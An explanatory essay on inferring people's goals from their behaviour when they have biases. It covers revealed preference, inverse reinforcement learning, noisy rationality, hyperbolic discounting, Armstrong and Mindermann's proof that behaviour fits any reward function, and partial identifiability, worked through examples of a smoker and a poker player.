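# Telling a person's goals from their biases by observing what they do

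## Goals, biases and observed choices: the basic ideas

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from a record of what they do. Economists do it to judge whether a tax or a pension rule leaves people better off. Machine-learning researchers build systems that do it to recommend films, plan routes or help with work. It is difficult because behaviour depends on more than what people want. People also act on false beliefs, plan badly and give in to temptation, and a record of their actions doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

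*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Suppose an automated assistant has only data on this person's purchases and movements, which include the smoking but not the wish to quit. Should the assistant keep cigarettes in stock or help the person stop?

Could any amount of behaviour, on its own, show whether the person's goal is to smoke or to quit? If not, will staying uncertain between the two goals lead an assistant to act well?

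### Reward functions, policies and planners

A reward function, which economists call a utility function, represents a person's goals by rating with a number how good each outcome or action is for them. It might give an evening without cigarettes a 2 and an evening with them a 1. A policy is a full description of what the person does in every situation. It might include smoking after dinner and on work breaks, and accepting a cigarette four times out of five when a friend offers one. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into the policy. With the reward function above, a flawless planner would produce a policy of not smoking, but one that gives far too much weight to the next ten minutes could produce a policy of daily smoking.

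An observer gets to see the policy at best, and usually only scraps of it. The reward function and the planner are both hidden, and the observer has to guess them together. Any pair that reproduces the observed policy is a decomposition of it, and the smoker has at least two. In one, a competent planner serves a reward function that favours smoking. In the other, a short-sighted planner serves a reward function that favours quitting. Both predict a cigarette after dinner tomorrow, and they call for opposite kinds of help. (The trouble goes well beyond smokers: there is a proof that behaviour alone is consistent with any goal at all.)

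### Revealed preference and its heir

The oldest way around the difficulty is to assume that people's choices directly reflect their preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behaviour on what he called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has shown that she prefers the first. Ten years later Samuelson wrote that the individual "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there is a consistent pattern to reveal.

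Many choices show what a person wants. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, and we can tell which she prefers without a theory of error. The paper distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually treat the two as the same. On that view, if a smoker spends ten dollars on cigarettes when the same money would have bought nicotine gum, cigarettes serve the smoker's interests better than gum.

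Machine learning researchers applied the same idea to sequences of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how the person chooses. It inverts reinforcement learning, in which a machine is given a reward function and learns by trial and error to score well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". In treating the behaviour as optimal, they made the same assumption as Samuelson.

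Ng and Russell recognized that even this assumption does not determine the reward function, because any given policy is optimal under many reward functions, always including one that assigns zero to everything. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a reasonable way to choose for a skilled driver, but for the smoker it would select a reward function under which smoking is much better than quitting.

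IRL is still useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use, in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly know their roads and want to arrive, so it is fairly safe to assume that they choose well. Recommendation feeds rely on a similar but much less safe assumption, that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

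### Allowing for random error

Nobody believes that people always pick the best option, and most current methods make some allowance for error. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution from statistical physics:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s,a) is the total reward they can expect from taking that action and continuing from there. The number β, zero or greater, sets how reliably they choose the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best one.

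If two options are worth 2 and 1, and β = 1, their weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72. The person therefore picks the better option with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73 per cent of the time. If the better option were worth 4, the person would pick it 95 per cent of the time. Errors become rarer as the stakes rise, which seems about right for a lot of human behaviour.

An observer can also use the formula to infer the gap between two options from someone's choices. If someone splits 100 choices 73 to 27, the natural logarithm of 73/27 is 0.99, so an observer who knows that β is 1 recovers the true gap of 1 almost exactly. The 27 slips are useful because without them the observer could tell which option was better but not by how much.

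The choices on those 27 evenings may not have been slips. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses the best option, but that part of the reward is invisible to the observer. Perhaps a friend was eating at the other restaurant on those evenings. Both explanations give identical choice probabilities, so even ordinary scatter in behaviour can be explained without assuming that anyone made a mistake.

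### The same mistake every day

A systematic bias is a departure from the best choice that recurs in a predictable direction. Unlike random errors, which fall on both sides of the best choice, it doesn't average out.

Suppose that the smoker really is better off by 1 unit on a day without cigarettes, and that β = 1. Noisy rationality then predicts smoking on 27 per cent of days, but the person smokes on all thirty days of the month. If quitting is better by 1, the probability of that record is 0.27 to the thirtieth power, or about 8 in a billion billion. If smoking is better by 1, the probability is 0.73 to the thirtieth power, or about 8 in 100,000. The second probability is about ten trillion times the first, and each further day of smoking multiplies the ratio by another 2.7, so an observer who relies on this formula becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the data accumulate.

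Adjusting β can't correct the inference. For any β of zero or more, the formula predicts that people choose the better of two options at least half the time, so under it someone who smokes nearly every day must like smoking better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a fixed β, a fitted β and a perfect model of the bias on simulated people with common human biases. Fitting β helped, but it could not always capture the biased behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that using the standard noisy model instead of the correct one gave very poor results, for instance when the simulated person was short-sighted.

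The noisy-rationality model goes wrong by assuming that a person's errors are independent of one another, when real people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and best, but the commuter takes A four days running. With the reward function known and fixed, the model still predicts B on day five with high confidence, because it doesn't use past errors to predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments the model predicted human behaviour no better than a random baseline.

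In their example the observer already knows what the commuter wants, so the result is a bad forecast. When the aim is to learn the reward function, it has to be allowed to vary, and the model can then correct its forecast by assigning a higher reward to route A. The model would now predict the commuter's choice correctly while being wrong about the commuter's goal, and the forecasting record would not reveal the error.

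### Where systematic errors come from

Psychologists have catalogued many such errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention loss aversion, anchoring, sensitivity to how a choice is worded, and misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities. Three sources of error matter most for inferring goals.

False beliefs are the simplest kind of bias. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. If a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, an observer who assumes she knows the risks will conclude that she likes risk, when she may be trying to avoid it. Similarly, a smoker may value his health but keep smoking because he thinks the damage is already done and quitting would change nothing.

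Limited planning is harder to classify, because some of it is sensible. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that someone who tried to compute every consequence of every action might end up unable to act. Theories of bounded optimality therefore describe the best procedure for deciding, given that thinking takes time and effort. A good procedure can still err in a consistent direction, and it isn't obvious that such errors should be called mistakes. For example, when a person can consider only a few possibilities, concentrating on the most extreme outcomes makes their estimates steadier but also skews them.

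The third source is time. Under hyperbolic discounting, people weight future rewards in such a way that their ranking of two delayed options can reverse as the options draw near. A simple version gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1+d). Offer someone $100 now or $110 tomorrow:

| Choice | Weighted value of $100 | Weighted value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
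| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

They take the $100 today. If both payments are a month further away, they prefer to wait the extra day for the $110. This is because a day's delay halves a payment's weight when it starts from today, but reduces it by only about 3 per cent when it starts from day 30, which is less than the extra $10 is worth. As the month passes, the two options become equally attractive when the $100 is nine days away, and after that the person prefers the $100. Someone who discounted by a constant percentage per day would never switch, because an extra day would always reduce a payment's weight by the same fraction.

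Beshears and colleagues work through a related model that fits the smoker well. In it, everything that isn't immediate counts at half its value. An investment takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. If the investment is giving up cigarettes, a person thinking about it in advance halves both the effort and the benefit. Quitting is then worth −2 + 3 = 1, so they plan to do it. On the day itself the effort counts in full, quitting is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and they put it off. They can sincerely make the same plan every month for years. Their plans and their actions reveal competing preferences, and the assistant with the shopping records has only the actions.

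Most people would say the plans are the goal, at least for smoking. That is a normative assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Beshears and colleagues acknowledge that cases like this need such an assumption.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

People who discount hyperbolically also differ in whether they predict the reversal. A naive chooser expects to keep their current preferences. A sophisticated chooser correctly predicts their future lapses and plans around them.

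Evans and colleagues place Alice and Beth in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, prefers the café on reflection and takes the shortest path to it. That path passes a donut store, and when she gets close she wants the donut more than the café and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would do the same on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one and reaches the café.

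If Alice had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a branch nearer her starting point. She didn't, which suggests that she was heading somewhere else. Evans and colleagues build on this kind of clue. Beth's detour is also a clue, but it has more than one possible explanation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, not known about the closure, and settled for the café. Similarly, a sophisticated smoker might pay more per pack to buy single packs instead of a carton, as a way of rationing them, and look to an observer like someone careless with money. What the observer can learn depends on which explanations they consider from the start.

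### Why not just copy the person?

Imitation learning avoids these problems by not trying to infer the goals behind a person's behaviour. It trains a system to predict what the person would do in each situation and then do the same, without assuming that the person's actions are good. With enough data it can work very well. But it copies everything the person does, including any mistakes, so an assistant trained on the smoker's records would learn to buy cigarettes at the usual times.

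The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a post on the Alignment Forum that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can distinguish the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model in machine learning, doesn't help identify those mistakes, because a model can predict a lapse perfectly without classifying it as a lapse.

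Christiano grants that this matters little in narrow domains. When driving from one place to another, people behave roughly rationally, and a crude model of error is good enough. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where a system would have to improve on human judgement. To isolate the difficulty, he poses the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. This version removes the problems of limited and noisy data, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

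## The proof that behaviour alone is consistent with any goal

The observer in Christiano's easy goal inference problem has a complete table of the person's behaviour. Christiano expects AI to come close to this without special effort, because ordinary progress will probably produce systems that predict people well and match expert performance. These systems would still lack a model of people's mistakes.

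Without a model of the person's errors, an observer has no basis for classing the cigarette after dinner as something to drop and the coffee as something to keep. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" and objects to treating it as an afterthought.

Christiano also thinks such a model is very hard to write down. Current error models, such as noisy rationality, are simple, but human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, his best single guess is that it would be something like reproductive success, which is not what the smoker asked for help with. Cognitive science might eventually supply a better answer, but he thinks it will more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

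All of this makes it plausible that the complete table is not enough, without proving it.

### Any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is consistent with any goal. Their observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, and so has nothing more to learn by watching. Rewards range from −1 to 1. A pair (p, R) of planner and reward function is compatible with the person, and is called a decomposition of the policy, if p(R) = π.

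An example with two situations and two possible actions is enough to follow the argument. A person smokes after dinner and abstains on a work break, and these two choices are their whole policy.

The theorem is that for every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. R could reward abstaining on both occasions, smoking on both, or smoking only at work, and this planner would still produce a person who smokes after dinner and abstains at work. Watching the smoker therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce this policy from any reward function.

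Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The obvious response is that nobody would take such a planner seriously, which is true. But an observer who rejects it is relying on a belief about how people plan, and the table of behaviour doesn't contain that belief. Probability theory makes the gap explicit:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p), summing over all planners p

The left side is how strongly the behaviour supports a given reward function. It is undefined without P(p), the probability of each planner before the observer sees any behaviour, and seeing more behaviour does not change this. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without an added assumption.

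Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes doesn't change either. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Extra environments don't necessarily help when the agent may be irrational, because its planner can be irrational in all of them.

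### Hedging guarantees only half

An assistant that can't tell which reward function is right can limit its regret only so far by choosing a cautious policy that does tolerably well by all of them. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the worst regret that any policy could have.

The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied a machine that observes a possibly falsified version of its own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the result to people by treating a person's actual policy as a corrupted version of the ideal one.

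The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R, and both are compatible with the person's behaviour. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals the assistant could achieve under R. The highest achievable total under −R is then −m. If the assistant's policy scores v under R, it scores −v under −R, so its regret is M − v under R and v − m under −R. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

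Suppose the assistant decides for the smoker in both situations, and in each one action is worth 1 and the other −1. The best total is 2 and the worst is −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. If the assistant tosses a fair coin for each decision, its expected total is 0 and its expected regret is 2, whichever actions are the good ones. If it follows a fixed plan, its regret could be 4, because some reward function makes both of its choices wrong. So if the aim is to limit the worst case and every reward function remains possible, the assistant can't do better than tossing a coin.

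Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a household robot that observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may be corrupting the reward signal. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, it might be making a mistake, because the reward for cakes could be the corrupted one and the shower could be truly good. They did not find their theorem surprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one.

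The bound also covers only the worst case and doesn't give the probability of that case. An assistant with good reason to think some reward functions are more likely than others can expect to do much better than a coin flip. Without such a reason, it may not, even if few readings are false. Everitt and colleagues assumed that many states are good and that at most two have false readings. They still constructed environments in which an agent that sought the true reward, and reasoned correctly from its prior beliefs, had the largest possible average regret, because it couldn't learn which states had the false readings.

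### Three decompositions nobody would propose

Scientists routinely face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores goals altogether looks like just the sort of contrivance that the razor should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They consider three decompositions, which they call degenerate. For the two-situation smoker, the reward functions are as follows:

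| Situation and action | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dinner, smoke (the actual choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| After dinner, abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work break, smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work break, abstain (the actual choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A reward of zero is paired with the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward is. Under this interpretation, the smoker wants nothing and just behaves this way.

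The reward function R_π assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. It is paired with a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The planner therefore picks smoking after dinner and abstaining on a work break. Under this pairing, the smoker is perfectly rational and wants exactly this pattern of behaviour.

The reward function −R_π is paired with an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward. The planner again chooses smoking after dinner, where smoking has a reward of −1 and abstaining has 0, and abstaining at work, where the rewards are reversed. In this interpretation, the smoker always chooses the action they hate.

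An assistant would behave very differently depending on which of these accounts it adopted. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. If it maximized R_π, it would reproduce the smoker's current habits, which is the imitation Christiano warned of. If it maximized −R_π, it would try to get the smoker to abstain after dinner and smoke at work. Two of the four choices in that table might happen to be good for the smoker.

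### Why simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The sequence 010101, continued for a million digits, has low complexity because a very short program prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because a program that prints them would have to list nearly all of them.

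Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's full policy is a million bits long. (A real person's would be far longer.) One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns any compatible pair into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise the pair and the instruction together would make a program for the policy shorter than a million bits.

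The degenerate pairs can also be built from the policy with little extra code. The indifferent planner is the policy's program plus an instruction to ignore the input, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner is a short search for the action with the highest reward, paired with a reward function that uses the policy's program to give 1 to an action the policy would choose and 0 to any other. If the extra code in each pair also takes 100 bits, each pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version, with a constant c in place of the 200.

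They prove a similar result about opposite goals. A sensible friend of the smoker would decompose the smoker's behaviour into a planner p and a reward function R. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse the signs back before it starts planning, gives a new pair, (−p, −R), that produces exactly the same behaviour. The two reversals add only a few symbols to the program. If R rewards quitting, −R rewards smoking by the same amount, so an assistant that gave the two equal probability would calculate an expected reward of zero for every action.

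Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much either. The greedy pair looks slow, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code. Asking only for a simple reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero, and asking only for a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it still allows a mixture, for example one in which the smoker is indifferent after dinner and greedy at work.

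### What is proved and what is argued

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest, and that a sensible pair and its negative are about equally simple. Small differences in length can still matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit. A difference of 20 bits, which could easily fit inside c, means odds of about a million to one. The proofs don't establish which of the nearly equal pairs is the shortest.

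To show that favouring simplicity leads to the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that the sensible decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones. They call this Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally.

The first argument is that human bias is intricate. In a well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need enough information to work out how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, because it is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners and always the same amount for the anti-greedy one.

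Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about bias depend on who is making them. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When researchers asked which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about risk, people gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side. If observers can agree about what someone did but disagree about which parts were mistakes, identifying the mistakes seems to require information that is not in the behaviour. Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour and haven't found one.

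The first and last of these arguments have a serious gap. They show that the sensible decomposition is complicated, but they need to show that it is more complicated than the behaviour. If a person's brain contained a goal and a biased planner, and the shortest program for the person's behaviour worked by running the two together, then the program for the policy would already include the sensible decomposition. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would include that decomposition plus some extra code, which would make them slightly longer. Occam's razor would then pick the right answer, and the proofs don't rule this case out.

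A related objection is that the reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain a history of events by laws acting on initial conditions. They could instead propose a law that lists everything that happens, with no initial conditions, and the same wrapping trick would make this law nearly as short as the real theory.

I don't think the comparison with physics is as damaging as it looks. Physicists can watch the same laws act on many different initial conditions, but nobody can watch one person's planner act on many known reward functions. Also, a physicist who only wants to predict events can tolerate a strange split between laws and conditions, while an assistant that gets the split between planner and goal wrong will pursue the wrong goal.

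The conjecture therefore depends on how brains work. If the brain has no separate component that holds a goal, the shortest program for a person's behaviour will probably not divide into a planner and a reward function, and adding a sensible division would make it longer. Such a brain seems more likely than one with a neat reward function inside it, so the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

The NIPS referees (2018) raised similar doubts about the submitted version of the paper. One said that the regret theorem was not new, that the complexity argument depended on a strong and unjustified assumption, and that the constants might be large enough to make the results unimpressive. This referee still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' defence of the assumption. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour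 without any experiments on humans.

### Six bidders with the same bids

Armstrong later restated the argument in terms of information. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so an observer must get the rest from somewhere else. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation.

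With illustrative prices, the bidder in the example offers $8 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer describes as sweet, and $6 for dark chocolate, which the auctioneer describes as sour. Before each sale, the auctioneer also mentions a random number. A high number raises the bid by $1 and a low number lowers it by $1.

The effect of the random number could be anchoring bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The gap between milk and dark has three possible explanations. The bidder may prefer milk. Or they may value dark at $8 and milk at $6, but the pleasant word "sweet" adds $2 to the milk bid and the unpleasant word "sour" takes $2 off the dark bid. Or the words may change how much they enjoy the chocolate, in which case there is no mistake. Combining the two explanations of the random number's effect with the three explanations of the gap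 gives six decompositions, all of which produce the same bids.

Armstrong argues that one can always save the rational account from another experiment by adding another reward. Suppose the bidder is allowed to choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers would choose a low one, so that they could enjoy naming a low price, while someone who knows they are prone to anchoring would choose their real valuation. But the rational account can also explain the second choice by adding a reward for naming one's real valuation when asked to pick a number. This reward seems absurdly contrived only to an observer who already assumes that people want money and have no special desire to perform well in auctions.

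The reply works as a point about what is logically possible. Armstrong also claims that the fully rational account will always be simpler than the truth, and that claim again depends on the unproved conjecture.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but depending on the languages, that number can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition of the smoker and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. In that language, Occam's razor gives the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, those that can express the wrapping and sign reversals in short programs. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

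A language designed around the smoker would be cheating, since its designer must already know the answer. A language rich in human concepts would be less artificial. It might have short expressions for temptation, regret and wishful thinking, and so the sensible account of the smoker might be short in it too. Using that language would mean making assumptions about people, but they could be good ones. Armstrong suggests something like this in *Preferences and biases*. If an AI system already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and have it treat the research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably get much closer than other approaches.

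### Asking the person

The theorem also applies to what the smoker says when asked about their goals. In Christiano's setting, a question is one of the things a person can observe, so the complete table includes the smoker's answer to every possible question. If the smoker says "I wish I could quit", the indifferent planner produces that sentence just as it produces the smoking. A less outlandish possibility is that the smoker enjoys smoking and also likes to be thought of as someone who is trying to stop.

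In practice, people learn a lot by asking, because they assume that certain statements, in certain circumstances, are roughly true. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, also by Armstrong, compares a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with an insecurely employed worker speaking on stage in front of the whole office. Most people would trust the first more. Expressions of regret and surprise also help, because they suggest that events did not match what the person expected or intended. But someone has to decide which behaviour counts as regret and which settings encourage honesty, and Armstrong expects them to draw on their own understanding of people.

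### Looking inside: Alice at poker

The theorem covers only what a person does, including what they say, not the process that leads to it. Two different processes can lead to the same action, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a hand of poker.

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Based on the cards alone, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

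Alice may want the money, in which case she has looked at the cards and concluded that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she has looked at his confident manner and concluded that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice is acting rationally by either.

Now suppose that Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call, so the action doesn't reveal Alice's goal, but anyone reading the code would say that the first version wants money and the second wants Bob.

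Variable names like "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning" help the reader of the code. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would need to work out which patterns of activity represent Bob, which represent winning, and which represent wanting. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help somewhat, since they can show how the brain handles particular concepts or images.

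Even a complete description of the mechanism can leave the goal unclear. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider uses the switch again, and so on. Its goal could be to press the first button, with the switch interfering; to press the second, with the switch freeing it to do so; or to press whichever button the switch currently indicates. In a forum exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a rule for turning the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

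The theorem covers only behaviour. Examining the mechanism that produces the behaviour can rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot, but it still requires an assumption about which parts of the mechanism count as its goals.

### How people read one another

A human friend who watched Alice for a few weeks could easily tell whether she wants Bob or his money. The friend would see whether she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong takes up this objection in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. On this view, the friend's evidence is good because the friend already has a detailed picture of what people are like. In principle, Alice could long for Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants his money, but the friend never considers this possibility because no human being is like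 that.

People's pictures of one another are also remarkably similar. Most of us agree about when someone is angry, and that drink makes people less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions which they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong is fairly optimistic as a result, and describes the problem of learning human values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Instead of working out the right assumptions from first principles, researchers could extract the ones people already use and build them into the machine. (Others have tried to learn the planner from data, with some assumptions to get started.)

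A commenter on the post objected that this replaces one problem with another similar one, because the assumptions are in people's heads, just as their preferences are, and behaviour doesn't determine either. People's judgements of one another can also be wrong. If a friend believes that Alice wants money, but would change their mind after learning more and thinking it over, a system that copied the friend's current belief would copy the error.

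Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but denied that either is impossible. He proposed finding the mental models in which people label some actions or outcomes as better than others, and constructing their preferences from those labels. This method uses information about the brain, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. It relies on the explicit normative assumption that the labels are what matter.

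The commenter thought this was more specific and raised new difficulties. A person who imagines what Alice wants has a mental model of Alice that includes labels for what is good and bad for her, and a machine would have to avoid mistaking those labels for the person's own. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to identify such models within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach to value learning than any other.

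## What can be recovered once the kind of bias is assumed

The proof that any goal fits any behaviour allows for every possible planner, but researchers who infer rewards in practice assume one, such as noisy rationality or hyperbolic discounting at a set rate, and ask which reward functions would lead it to the observed choices. This rules out the strangest explanations. If the smoker is noisily rational, for example, he can't hate every cigarette he chooses. But several reward functions usually still fit the observed choices, and they can differ on things an assistant needs to know.

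### Different rewards, same behaviour

If a model of choice produces the same policy from two reward functions, no amount of data on that policy can distinguish them. A reward function is identifiable under a model if no other reward function produces the same policy, and partially identifiable if others do.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes the ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the policy the same. For a single noisy choice, the only such change is adding the same amount to every option's reward, which is harmless.

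Sequences of choices allow more serious changes. Suppose that the smoker can stay at home or walk to a kiosk, where he can buy cigarettes or leave without them. Here are two accounts of what he wants:

| Action | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the kiosk | 0 | 10 |
| Buy cigarettes | 10 | 0 |
| Leave without buying | 0 | −10 |

In account A, the smoker wants cigarettes. In account B, he loves the walk to the kiosk, gets nothing from the cigarettes and hates leaving empty-handed. If he doesn't discount the future, in both accounts walking there and buying is worth 10, and walking there and leaving without buying is worth 0. Once he is at the kiosk, buying is worth 10 more than leaving in both accounts. A noisily rational smoker would therefore behave the same way under either account.

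The general recipe for such pairs is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′|s,a) − h(s), summing over next situations s′

where γ is the discount factor, the constant fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. The function h can assign any number to each situation. In the example it is 10 at the kiosk and 0 elsewhere. It works like an advance that the person receives on arriving somewhere and repays on leaving, so it cancels out over any route.

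The cancellation depends on where each action leads. Suppose the kiosk closes and the same walk now ends at a bus stop. Under account A the smoker has no reason to go, but under account B the walk is still worth 10. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that agree perfectly in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. This is a problem for an assistant, since its job is to change the person's options.

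### Too many unknowns

So far the observer has known how patient the smoker is and what he expects each action to lead to. If these are also unknown, the shortage of data gets much worse. With two situations, the smoker's policy consists of two numbers, the probability that he smokes after dinner and the probability that he smokes on a work break. From these two numbers the observer would have to infer nine unknowns. Four are rewards, one for each action in each situation, and one is his discount factor. The other four are his beliefs about how likely each action in each situation is to lead to dinner next.

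Without further restrictions, choices do not determine the rewards, the discount factor and the beliefs together, a general result that Rawat and Rust trace to papers published between 1993 and 2002. A change in one of these unknowns can offset a change in another. If quitting appears to be worth 2 to the smoker, he may be sure that it would bring a benefit of 2, or he may think it has a one-in-five chance of bringing a benefit of 10. In the second case, if the true chance is much higher, a doctor could change his mind by telling him so.

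Economists usually fill this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and they often fix the discount factor in advance. Assuming rational expectations makes the problem manageable by ruling out false beliefs, so it would give the wrong answer for a smoker who thinks the damage is already done. Researchers can sometimes treat the rewards as known instead and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer from players' serve directions how they thought direction affected their chances.

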